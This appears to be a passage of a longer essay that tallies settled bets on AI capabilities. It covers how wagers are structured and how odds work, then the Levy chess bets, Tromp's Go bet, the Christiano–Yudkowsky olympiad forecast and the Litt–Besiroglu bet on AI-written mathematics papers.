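# What settled bets on AI capabilities show about skeptics and optimists

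## What counts as a settled AI bet, and who is the skeptic

An AI bet is an agreement between named people about whether a machine will reach a stated ability by a stated date, with something for the loser to pay. People have made such bets since 1968, at first about chess and later about Go, mathematics, exam papers, household robots and economic growth. The sums are mostly small, often a few hundred dollars, but the bets are interesting because the parties had to write down what they were predicting and by when, so that one of them could be declared the winner. In public arguments about the future of AI, people use words like "soon" and "hype", and either side can later say it meant something else.

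The optimist in an AI bet says the capability will arrive by the deadline, and the skeptic says it will not. "Optimist" describes only the forecast, and some people who bet on fast progress dread it. Counting each side's wins looks like an easy way to learn whose judgment of AI has been better. When the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, opened a public register of wagers called Long Bets, Wired reported a similar hope, that the register would show what kinds of people are right most reliably.

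The reliability of a count like that depends on how one decides what qualifies as a bet, when a bet is over, and whom to call a skeptic.

### The parts of a bet

A complete bet has a claim, a deadline, terms (the written test that decides who has won), a judge, stakes and odds. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which five people agreed on the social network X in August 2026, has all six in unusual detail. The claim is that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year, and the deadline is the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 between them on yes. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 on no.

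The terms are much longer than the claim because they address disputes the parties might otherwise have in 2034. Output per head must be at least 15% above its highest quarterly level on record up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession does not qualify. Only humans count as population. Otherwise, if a statistical office started counting AI systems as people, measured output per head would fall, and the fast-growth side could lose even though the growth it predicted had happened. The figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bureau's third estimate decides the bet, later revisions do not reopen it, and a neutral arbiter rules on any dispute.

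Bettors who skip this work can end up with no result. In 2017 the blogger behind Nintil bet the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage $100 that no bot would beat professional players of the video game StarCraft in 2018. The AI company DeepMind then built AlphaStar, which beat two professionals, but it may have won by issuing commands faster than a person could. Both men had assumed a fair match but had not defined one. Nintil's *A list of all my bets* lists the bet's status as "Unclear".

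An official statistic, a third party or one of the bettors can settle a bet. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager with Michael Vassar on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Most of its terms come from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to decide the bet if the two men could not. Sometimes the skeptic is the judge. In *AI Bet!*, the economist Bryan Caplan marks an AI's answers to his own exams in a bet with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who may appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok. The mathematician Daniel Litt will likewise rule on his own bet with Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, about whether AI can write first-rate mathematics papers. This is a conflict of interest, but an optimist may have to accept it to get a bet on a matter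 of expert taste. Litt wrote under Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, that he intends to give Besiroglu the win if the situation is unclear.

Stakes and payment terms vary too. The Long Now Foundation requires at least $200 from each side upfront and pays the winner's chosen charity, while the growth bettors put no money in escrow and rely on their reputations. Someone who bets on catastrophe has to be paid first, because they could not collect after dying. Caplan (2017) paid $100 in advance to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

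### Odds and the break-even probability

The odds of a yes-or-no bet determine how likely a bettor must be to win to break even on average. A bettor who risks an amount R to win an amount W, and wins with probability p, gains pW − (1 − p)R on average. This is zero when p = R / (R + W), the break-even probability. Someone who risks $250 to win $750 breaks even at 250/1,000, or 25%. The opponent, who risks $750 to win $250, breaks even at a 75% chance of the opposite outcome.

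The phrase "3:1 odds" does not show who risks more. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt as saying he "gave" Besiroglu 3:1, so Litt risks three dollars to win one. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* to bet that no more than one of seven AI milestones would occur, at even odds for a 2026 deadline or at 3:1 "in our favor" for 2030. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for a system that can do most of what human minds can do.) In the 2030 version, they risked one dollar to win three. Nathan Helm-Burger took that bet, risking $1,500 to win $500.

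Two of Caplan's bets show how widely odds can vary. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes his agreement to pay Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Caplan (2016) lists his own wagers, starting with $200 against $1 that the politician Ron Paul would not become the next US president.

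| Bettor and claim | Risks | To win | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill: 15% US growth in a year by the end of 2033 | $10,000 | $40,000 | 20% |
| Karnofsky: world output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% |
| Helm-Burger: at least two of seven AI milestones by 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% |
| Caplan: Ron Paul will not be the next president | $200 | $1 | 99.5% |

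Caplan won the last of these. A simple count of wins treats the dollar he won the same as a win at even odds, so it can make whoever prefers safe bets look better than they should.

The break-even figure is only a lower bound on the probability that a profit-seeking bettor assigns to winning. MacAskill could have made the same bet whether he thought the chance of explosive growth was 25% or 80%. Barnett wrote that he thought he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet but took it because its expected value was still positive. That reasoning is coherent at a 25% break-even, and a loss would not by itself show that he had bet badly.

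Long Bets wagers are always at even odds, but a bettor needs more than a 50% chance of winning to break even, because the winner's charity doesn't receive all the investment growth. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, the foundation invests both stakes and gives the winner's charity the stakes plus half the growth. If money grows by a factor G over the life of the bet, a winner who staked S sends S(1 + G) to charity, while the same S in an ordinary charitable fund would have become SG. The bettor therefore needs a probability of winning of G / (1 + G), which is two-thirds if the money doubles. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) raises this problem, which is worst for the decades-long bets that people like to make about AI.

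### Money, forecasts, concessions and offers

The argument for counting only money bets has weaknesses. A stake can make people careful about terms, and it makes the loser do something visible. But a hundred dollars is not much to most of these bettors, and *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a statistics blog, points out that people also bet to make a point or for laughs.

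Public forecasts can be more informative than a bet because each side states a probability. In November 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* works out what each would earn in "epistemic credit", with no money involved. Someone who initially trusts both men equally would multiply each man's weight by the probability he gave to what then happened. A gold medal would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's (0.16 / 0.08), which is one bit of evidence. No gold medal would raise Christiano's relative weight by a factor of about 1.1 (0.92 / 0.84), or roughly an eighth of a bit. A reader objected that a doubling was far too strong when neither man had studied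 the question closely, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update much less.

Neither of them expected the medal. Counting their exchange as a money bet would record a gold as a win for an optimist who had put the odds at about five to one against. The tally therefore has a main list for money bets and a separate forecast list for public probability forecasts between named opponents. Results on the forecast list don't count toward the main total. Anonymous trades on prediction markets go on neither list because nobody can identify the two sides.

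Conceded bets are harder to classify. A strict compiler would wait for the terms to be met or the deadline to pass, because a concession depends partly on temperament, and some losers pay early while others hold out for a technicality. But a person who gives up money has made a costly admission, and leaving such cases out would discard some of the clearest results. Barnett conceded the 2022 bet in March 2023, nearly three years before the earlier of its two deadlines, and Besiroglu conceded that December. The main list includes conceded bets and marks them, so that anyone who prefers the strict rule can exclude them. Litt has said that he now expects to lose to Besiroglu, but he has not conceded and the bet runs to 2030, so it stays off the list. The growth bet is also off the list. When it settles, it will count once, although it consists of three separate pairings, because a single GDP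 figure decides all three.

An offer that nobody accepted does not count as a settled bet, because there is no opponent to win or lose. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, an AI safety researcher offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, after hearing Burja say on a podcast that it would not. Those odds imply that the researcher is at least 91% confident, but the offer becomes a bet only if someone accepts it. The Long Now Foundation likewise treats a published prediction as a bet only when the predictor has accepted a challenger and they have agreed on stakes. Metaculus also separates the wagers in Caplan's public inventory from those he only offered to make.

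A refused offer doesn't necessarily show that the other camp doubts its own claims. As readers of the 2022 offer pointed out, someone who sincerely expects AI to upend the world within a few years may still refuse a bet, because they would have little use for money paid out afterwards.

Bounties don't count either, for similar reasons. When a sponsor offers a prize for the first machine to do something, nobody owes the sponsor money if no machine does it, and the sponsor often hopes to award the prize.

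The claim must also concern what AI can do or what its use brings about in the world. This excludes *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a $5,000 against $25,000 wager on the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. It also excludes Caplan's doomsday bet with Yudkowsky, which is about whether humanity survives, because people who fully agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about that.

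### Assigning sides bet by bet

Sorting people once into skeptics and optimists would credit some results to the wrong camp, because people change sides. Barnett and Besiroglu were the skeptics in their 2022 offer. By December Barnett had shortened his forecasts, as he explained in *Updating my AI timelines*, and in January 2023 he bet Caplan $500 that the AI would do well in the exams. He had not yet conceded the earlier bet, so for some weeks he was a skeptic in one bet and an optimist in another. Besiroglu took the optimist's side against Litt in March 2025.

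People can take opposite sides of a bet without holding opposite views of AI. When Christiano gave his 8%, he also put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25%, and he said an olympiad gold might move that to 40%. Yudkowsky thought the world might end first. Compared with most of the public, both were believers in powerful AI, and they disagreed about one contest over four years. Christiano counts as the skeptic in that exchange, but the label would badly misdescribe his views in other contexts.

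The odds of a bet can also make it unclear who is a skeptic. Barnett and Besiroglu wrote their offer to rebut a post that gave more than a 30% chance that dangerously capable AI was three to seven years away. Several readers replied that the terms did not contradict the post at all. A bettor who needs only a 25% chance of winning can bet against the milestones being met by 2030 while still thinking them more likely than not, and some readers concluded that Barnett and Besiroglu had short timelines themselves. Barnett answered that there was a huge gap between AI doing well on a handful of tests and AI reshaping the economy. Both points are fair. In the tally, "skeptic" therefore means only a person who took the "no" side of particular terms at particular odds.

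### Four domains, and where a mixed bet goes

The tally sorts its entries into four domains: games; mathematics; language, images and reasoning tests; and real-world use, which covers robots, self-driving cars and the economy. An entry's domain depends on the terms of the bet, not on any larger question the parties had in mind. The $500 olympiad wager with Vassar counts as mathematics, even though the optimist believed that once AI beat people at mathematics, humans would no longer be better at anything fundamental.

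The 2022 offer fits no single domain. Its seven milestones were high scores on sets of general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks, an olympiad gold medal, a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware (or an equally extreme amount of computation), a robot that could handle the dishes, and a Tesla that drove 100,000 miles with fewer than one major mistake. Splitting it up would turn one wager into several results, so a mixed bet counts as one result in one domain, and goes under real-world use if any of its conditions belongs there. But two test scores could decide the 2022 bet with no robot or car involved, so a win for the optimists there is weak evidence about machines in the physical world.

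## Settled bets on chess and Go

The oldest bets in the tally are about games, and skeptics won the two best-known ones. Each of those skeptics lost to a program after the deadline, eleven years after it in chess and one year after it in Go.

### David Levy's ten years

In August 1968 David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, attended a conference on artificial intelligence at Edinburgh University. At a party he won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of the field. McCarthy told him that a computer program would be able to beat him within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong. Levy and Newborn (1982) describe in *The Levy Bet* how the party's host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

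Levy bet that no program would beat him in a tournament match by August 1978. The stakes were even, and £500 was a serious sum for Levy. Ginger_GM, in *The History of Computer Chess*, quotes him as saying that he was earning £895 a year at the time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, the total more than doubled when Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California joined McCarthy's side. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* puts the final figure at £1,250, or about seventeen months of Levy's 1968 salary. It also describes the researchers as predicting a win over the world champion, a much harder claim than the one they bet on.

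For most of the decade nobody tested the bet, because Levy thought no program was good enough for a formal match. Starting in 1977, he won three short matches against different programs over about a year. He had become less confident, though, and with a year left on the bet he told Sports Illustrated, "I'd need odds the next time" (*Let's Go Big Beige Machine*, 1977).

The deciding match began in Toronto on 26 August 1978. Levy played Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program that ran on a Cyber 176 mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He only had to avoid losing the six-game match, so three points were enough. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* records a draw, two wins for Levy, a loss and another win, for a score of 3½–1½. He lost the fourth game after dropping his usual quiet style for the Latvian Gambit, a sharp and doubtful opening.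 Some accounts give the result as 4½–1½, probably because the program's team defaulted the sixth game, as Ginger_GM reports.

Levy reported in a newsletter the following February that McCarthy, Michie and Papert had paid promptly, but that Kozdrowicki had not paid or responded positively to several calls and letters. One match decided all four wagers, so they count as one win for the skeptic, regardless of Kozdrowicki's debt.

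Levy then won a second, five-year bet by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. The Chessprogramming wiki mentions this bet but not the other party or the stake, so it is not on the main list. Levy also offered $1,000 for the first program to beat him, and the magazine Omni added $4,000.

Deep Thought, the reigning computer world champion, won the $5,000 by beating Levy 4–0 in London on 12 and 13 December 1989. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* notes that he had not played serious chess for more than ten years, yet the bookmakers' odds before the match strongly favoured him. The match finally bore out McCarthy's view of what programs could do, but it does not count as a win for the optimists because the money was a bounty, not a bet.

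### Two wagers on a single endgame

Levy made two smaller bets on a narrower question, whether a computer could play the ending of king, rook and pawn against king and rook without error. In 1974 he bet the programmers of the chess program CHAOS $100 that they could not make it play that ending correctly for both sides within a year. They paid him at the next year's tournament and admitted that the task was so hard they had not started.

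Levy tried again in 1977 with Vladimir Arlazarov, of the Soviet chess program Kaissa, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka. Yuri Averbakh, president of the Soviet chess federation and an authority on endgames, agreed to be the arbiter. About a year later Levy learned that he had lost. Arlazarov may have had an advantage. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a Russian paper on the computer analysis of a rook endgame, written by people who also published with him. It appeared in August 1977, the same month as the championship where he and Levy made the bet.

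Levy had assumed that a program would have to play the ending by looking ahead move by move, and in a bar in the mid-1970s he said that computers would never manage it. Ken Thompson, who wrote the chess program Belle, heard him and went to his room to do the calculations. He concluded that a computer could work out the right answer for every position in advance and look it up in a table. Levy dismissed the idea, and Thompson spent about ten years building such tables.

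### John Tromp and the first-dan program

Go players rank amateurs in kyu, which count down to 1 as a player improves, and then in dan, which count up. A first-dan player, or shodan, is a strong amateur but far below a professional. In 1997 Darren Cook, a British software developer who worked on computer Go, asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach shodan. John Tromp, a Dutch researcher ranked 1-kyu, wondered whether people would still be so optimistic if they had to bet $1,000 on their estimates. He offered to bet that "I won't be beaten in a 10 game match before the year 2011" (quoted on computer-go.info), and Cook accepted.

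Programs were then very weak. In 1998 the computer scientist Martin Müller gave Many Faces of Go, one of the better ones, a head start of 29 stones and still won. (Nine is normally the most that a player gives.)

Cook waited until the last four days of the bet, which made sense because programs were improving. The two men had to settle much that the 1997 wording had left open. They scheduled seven games instead of ten, from 28 to 31 December 2010, at the same venue as the London Open Go Tournament and with the same time limits of 90 minutes a player plus overtime. The computer was harder to agree on. The original terms allowed any hardware that Cook could bring to the playing site, which had not seemed to matter much in 1997. By 2010 programs played better with more computing power, and one had already used an 800-node supercomputer to beat a professional with a nine-stone head start. Even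 Cook thought a cluster of twenty machines would be unreasonable. They agreed that the first two games would use a computer in the room and that the rest could use a remote one.

Tromp beat Many Faces of Go 4–0. In a poll on the forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters had picked Tromp to win, 7 had picked the computer, and 5 had chosen a joke option.

But Many Faces was probably not the strongest program. Zen had reached 3-dan on the online Go server KGS, and computer-go.info said before the match that it ought to be able to beat Tromp, but Zen's author did not enter it. It is hard to say whether Zen would have won, because KGS ranks are more generous than European ones and Tromp was by then a European 2-dan. Readers of the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) estimated that 5-dan on KGS was worth about 3-dan in Europe. That would put the 2010 version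 of Zen slightly below Tromp, though the match would at least have been much closer.

Tromp played Zen a year later. The American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) describes a best-of-five match on KGS beginning on 13 January 2012, with Tromp playing from New York and the program, written by Yoji Ojima, connecting from Japan. Zen won 3–1 on 18 January. The accounts of the rerun mention no new stake, so the list includes only the 2010 match.

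### What changed in Go

Older Go programs relied on rules and evaluations that programmers had written by hand. By the mid-2000s progress had slowed, and the best programs gained little from faster processors. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a method that could make use of the extra speed, and a French team was working on a closely related one, which it used in its program MoGo. Both were forms of Monte Carlo tree search, which plays thousands of partly random games from the current position and judges each possible move by how often the games that follow it end in a win. It spends more of these games on the moves that are doing well, so its play tends to get stronger with more computing time.

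Zen combined this method with built-in knowledge of Go. The 2012 blog post at first described Zen as having almost no such knowledge, but readers who followed computer Go corrected that. They explained that Zen's trial games were far from purely random, since its developers had written in patterns and special handling for several common situations. Tree search gave programmers a framework in which extra knowledge and extra computing power could both improve play, but reaching Tromp's level still took several years of work after 2006.

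The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that in March 2012 the program Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a top professional, first with a five-stone head start and then with four. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

### The games list

| Bet | Stake | What the optimist needed | Deadline | Winner |
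|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy v. McCarthy, Michie, Papert and Kozdrowicki, 1968 | £500, later £1,250 | A program beats Levy in a match | August 1978 | Skeptic |
| Levy v. the CHAOS programmers, 1974 | $100 | CHAOS plays a rook ending correctly | 1975 | Skeptic |
| Levy v. Arlazarov, 1977 | Scotch against vodka | A program plays the same ending correctly | Probably one year | Optimist |
| Tromp v. Cook, 1997 | $1,000 | A program beats Tromp in a match | End of 2010 | Skeptic |

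That makes three wins for skeptics and one for optimists. The Arlazarov bet is the least certain entry because Levy did not state its deadline, though he called it "similar" to the CHAOS bet, which suggests one year. Counting only bets with cash stakes and a written deadline would exclude it, leaving three wins for skeptics and none for optimists. Levy was the skeptic in three of the four entries, so the count is much better evidence about his judgment of computer chess than about skeptics in general.

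Müller's 1998 game is not on the list, although people bet money on it, because the participants' recollections conflict too much to establish the terms. One participant later remembered a bet of perhaps $5 between the two sides, whereas Müller remembered an experiment on which other people had placed side bets.

Poker, shogi and the 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol also have no entry, because none has a settled money bet between named people with documented terms. The $1 million for the winner of the 2016 match was a prize rather than a bet, and so was the Ing Foundation's offer in Taiwan of more than $1 million for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a head start. When the foundation ended its sponsorship after 2001, only its smaller prizes had been claimed. The only documented candidate in video games is Nintil's StarCraft bet, which has no clear result.

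### How late the optimists were

Levy and Tromp won because each had bet only that no program would beat him by a set date. Losing to a program later did not make either bet a bad one. McCarthy gave programs ten years to beat Levy, and they needed at most twenty-one. Cook gave them until the end of 2010 to beat Tromp, and they needed at most a year and eighteen days more.

These delays are upper limits, because each is measured to the next match the skeptic lost, and a program may have been good enough before then. In chess, the last good evidence that programs were not yet good enough is Levy's win over Cray Blitz in 1984, so the delay after his 1978 deadline could be anywhere from about six to eleven years. In Go, the delay could be close to zero if Zen would have beaten Tromp in December 2010. A tally counts both bets as wins for the skeptic, though the optimist in Go may have been a year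 or less from winning and those in chess were several years away.

The results depended on the skeptics' skill as well as the programs'. Tromp was a 1-kyu when he made the bet and a European 2-dan when he played the match, so Cook needed a stronger program than he would have at the time of the bet. Levy became a specialist in playing against computers. A chess column in The Spectator (1989) described how he steered games into blocked positions with little scope for tactics, where the program would sooner or later drift into a lost position without recognising it. A stronger player who knew less about computers might have been tempted into complications and lost. McCarthy had bet that a program would beat a good amateur, but ten years later it had to beat one of the people who best understood programs' weaknesses. By 1989 Levy was badly out of practice, which favoured the programs instead.

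Steady progress would have made these delays easier to predict. Chess programs did improve fairly steadily, mostly by searching further ahead on faster machines, and the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes grandmasters losing to two programs in 1989. In Go, someone who extrapolated from the programs of 2005 would have expected Tromp to keep winning long after 2010. The method used by the programs that overtook him appeared about nine years into his thirteen-year bet, and it looked nothing like the way people play. The 2012 blogger admitted that he had expected a strong Go program to require a deep understanding of how humans think. Levy made much the same mistake about endgames when he dismissed Thompson's tables.

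Some of Levy's other forecasts were less successful than his bet. In 1973 he wrote that he would win in 1978 and would still win if the bet were extended by ten years. He was right, since no program beat him in a match before December 1989. In the same passage he speculated that no program would earn the International Master title before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

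## Settled bets on mathematics

Skeptics won most of the settled bets on games, but optimists have done better in mathematics. In the best-known case, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky exchanged forecasts about an olympiad gold medal, with no money at stake. The best-documented money bet was between Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu, about research papers. It is on the main list because Litt conceded in August 2026, more than three years before the deadline; expecting to lose would not have been enough.

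### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the olympiad gold

Christiano's 8% was a revised figure. When the two men began arguing in November 2021, his snap judgment was that an AI could not win an olympiad gold by 2025. Within a week, he had looked up old problems and the scores that had earned medals, and raised his estimate. He later explained on the page of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market about the forecast, that he thought he had made the classic mistake of overestimating how hard tasks in his own domain would be for a machine.

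Yudkowsky said "at least 16%" and that he would have to look into it before going higher. Christiano encouraged him to publish a higher number if he believed one, because a bolder forecast would earn more credit if it came true. Yudkowsky did not raise his forecast, and Christiano wrote in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that, after emailing him, he was treating it as exactly 16%.

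The two men had borrowed their test from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. The challenge's rules required developers to release the AI openly before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this was a foolish obstacle and said his 16% was the probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano had in mind an AI built before the contest it entered. They did not settle the difference until July 2025. A few days before that year's contest, with the market at 45%, Christiano published his rules for conceding or claiming victory.

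His rules required the developers to finish the AI before 15 July. It had to work within the contestants' time limit of 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, and only complete solutions would count. It could write proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. Developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. Christiano said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also admitted that public progress over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

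### A point short in 2024, a gold in 2025

An AI had nearly won gold the year before. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of the threshold for gold. Another point would not have won Yudkowsky the exchange under Christiano's rules, because the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

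In July 2025, an experimental model from OpenAI and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Both were large language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. In 2024, experts translated the problems into formal languages first.

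The evidence for Google's result is better than for OpenAI's. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the IMO's own coordinators graded the model's answers by the criteria they used for students. They also say that the coordinators did not validate the system or how Google ran it, so outsiders still have to trust the company about the time limit and what help the model had. Google gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach olympiad questions. OpenAI did not use the IMO's coordinators. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), former medallists graded its proofs.

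Christiano had agreed to accept company grading, so either result was enough, and he confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. The exchange goes on the forecast list as a win for the optimist.

If the bet had kept the Grand Challenge's open-release rule, the skeptic would have won, because neither company had made its winning model available before the contest. A smaller market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), was on whether the public could have produced gold-medal solutions with an AI they already had access to, and it resolved "no". Yudkowsky had objected to the open-release rule in writing in 2021, and that objection decided the outcome.

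Christiano was also wrong about how AI would win gold. He had worried mainly about a traditional automated theorem prover, which might solve the problems that suit machines and win gold in a year when the threshold was 28 or lower. This is roughly what nearly happened in 2024. He had not expected language models to win gold by solving five problems in a year with a threshold of 35.

### The hardest problem

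Christiano made another forecast at the same time, and it did better. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the same conditions. He would have preferred to choose the problem after seeing each paper, but he committed to a rule in advance to avoid disputes. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, problems about counting and arrangements). In those cases, Problem 3 would count instead. Christiano thought that combinatorics problems that need a fresh idea would be the hardest for machines.

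In 2024, the rule picks Problem 3. Problem 6 that year was algebra, because it was about a function on the rational numbers that satisfies a certain equation (Chen, *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*). The IMO's text of Problem 3 describes a sequence in which each new term, after a certain point, is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. This is combinatorics, so the exception applies. AlphaProof did not solve Problem 3, but it solved Problem 6, which only five contestants solved and which Google DeepMind called the hardest in the competition.

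By Google DeepMind's description, the "hardest" problem would have been Problem 6 instead, which an AI solved. Christiano could still have pointed to the time limit, since AlphaProof may have needed days to solve it. But his rule worked as he intended, because it led him to a problem that was harder for a machine.

The rule is easier to apply in 2025, because Problem 3 was number theory and Problem 6 was combinatorics. Neither exception applies, so Problem 6 counts as the hardest. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 by 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. Only about 6 of some 600 contestants solved it, and according to *Vibe Reasoning* (2025), public reports indicate that no AI system scored any points on it. The AI company Harmonic also had a gold-level system that year, which produced computer-checked proofs.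 *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the system also solved every problem except Problem 6.

So the event to which Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen in either year. This does not count as a win for the skeptic on the forecast list, because Yudkowsky never gave his own probability, although Christiano had invited him to.

One reader of the 2022 post said that an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem, as Christiano had defined it, than to win gold, and that he would bet on it. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, argued the reverse. He thought programs could already grind through most geometry problems and that in a favourable year an AI might score 35 points "without having capabilities remotely enough to tackle the combinatorics #6". He was thinking of the 2015 exam and of specialised solvers, but in 2025 AI systems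 did score 35 points and fail to solve problem 6.

### How much the 2025 paper showed

Christiano had said in advance that if an AI won gold, he would expect powerful AI sooner and raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to very powerful AI, from 30% to about 50%. He added that he would update somewhat less if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also expected to learn little from the result about deep facts of intelligence, or about whether one can forecast AI by extending trends, because olympiad results had almost no trend to extend.

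*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, goes further. It bases its argument on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US olympiad team and wrote the solution notes on the 2024 contest. An olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen rated five of the 2025 problems at 25 or below and Problem 6 at 50, a level that only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000.

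| Problem (2025) | Subject | Chen's rating | Solved by OpenAI's and Google's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five. Google had announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 US olympiad, and the hard problem that AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so nobody could tell whether the new language models had caught up with AlphaProof. Publicly available models also did fairly well on the 2025 contest. Given several tries, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 and earned substantial partial credit on the two rated 15.

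Most of the models' proofs took the route a well-trained contestant would, trying obvious approaches until one worked. The models had the most trouble with Problem 1, which was the easiest for people. A contestant can see that removing a line along one side of a triangular arrangement of points leaves a smaller copy of the same puzzle, and Chen's solution covers this step in one sentence. The models needed paragraphs of algebra, perhaps because they could not picture the triangle. Epoch AI did credit them with reliability, since each model had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

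This argument is convincing about the months before the contest, but it applies less well to the four years that Christiano and Yudkowsky were forecasting. Anyone who followed AI closely in June 2025 would have known that most of these problems were within reach. In February 2022, an OpenAI post titled *Solving (Some) Formal Math Problems* prompted Christiano to write up the forecasts. A gold in 2025 was therefore good evidence against an 8% forecast made in 2022, but weak evidence of a sudden jump that summer.

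The exact year depended partly on luck. Four perfect solutions fell one point short of gold in 2024, and five were just enough in 2025, when Chen rated none of the five as hard. On a normal paper with two hard problems, the same models might have solved only four and earned silver, in which case Christiano would have won the bet.

### Litt and Besiroglu

The bet between Litt and Besiroglu was about much harder mathematics than school-level problems. In March 2025, Litt posted a thread on X mocking inflated claims about AI. In the discussion that followed, he said that models would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu expected it sooner and proposed a bet, putting up $250 against Litt's $750.

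Besiroglu summarised the terms on a prediction market he set up. By March 2030, the best AI models would have to be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, published in 2025. The AI would have to work without detailed mathematical guidance, on a computing budget of $100,000 per paper. Litt, whose research is in number theory and algebraic geometry, would be the judge, and no journal would have to accept the papers. Litt said at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by March 2030, but was quite unlikely to write one alone.

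Litt changed his mind within a year. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Harmonic's system converted the proofs into a form a computer could check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* calls these problems low-hanging fruit. Problem 397 was the same as a question on a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, and others were minor and could be solved with known methods. The following month, Marginal Revolution quoted Litt as saying he expected to lose. He said he had updated slowly over the past year and did not point to a single breakthrough.

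By April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) had reported that some AI results matched discoveries in professional journals, though none was a world-beating breakthrough. Two larger announcements followed, within a fortnight of each other. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that an AI model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939, and that the result had held up to checking by the next morning. On 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, produced by an internal version of its model Astra. OpenAI said the main result on each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade.

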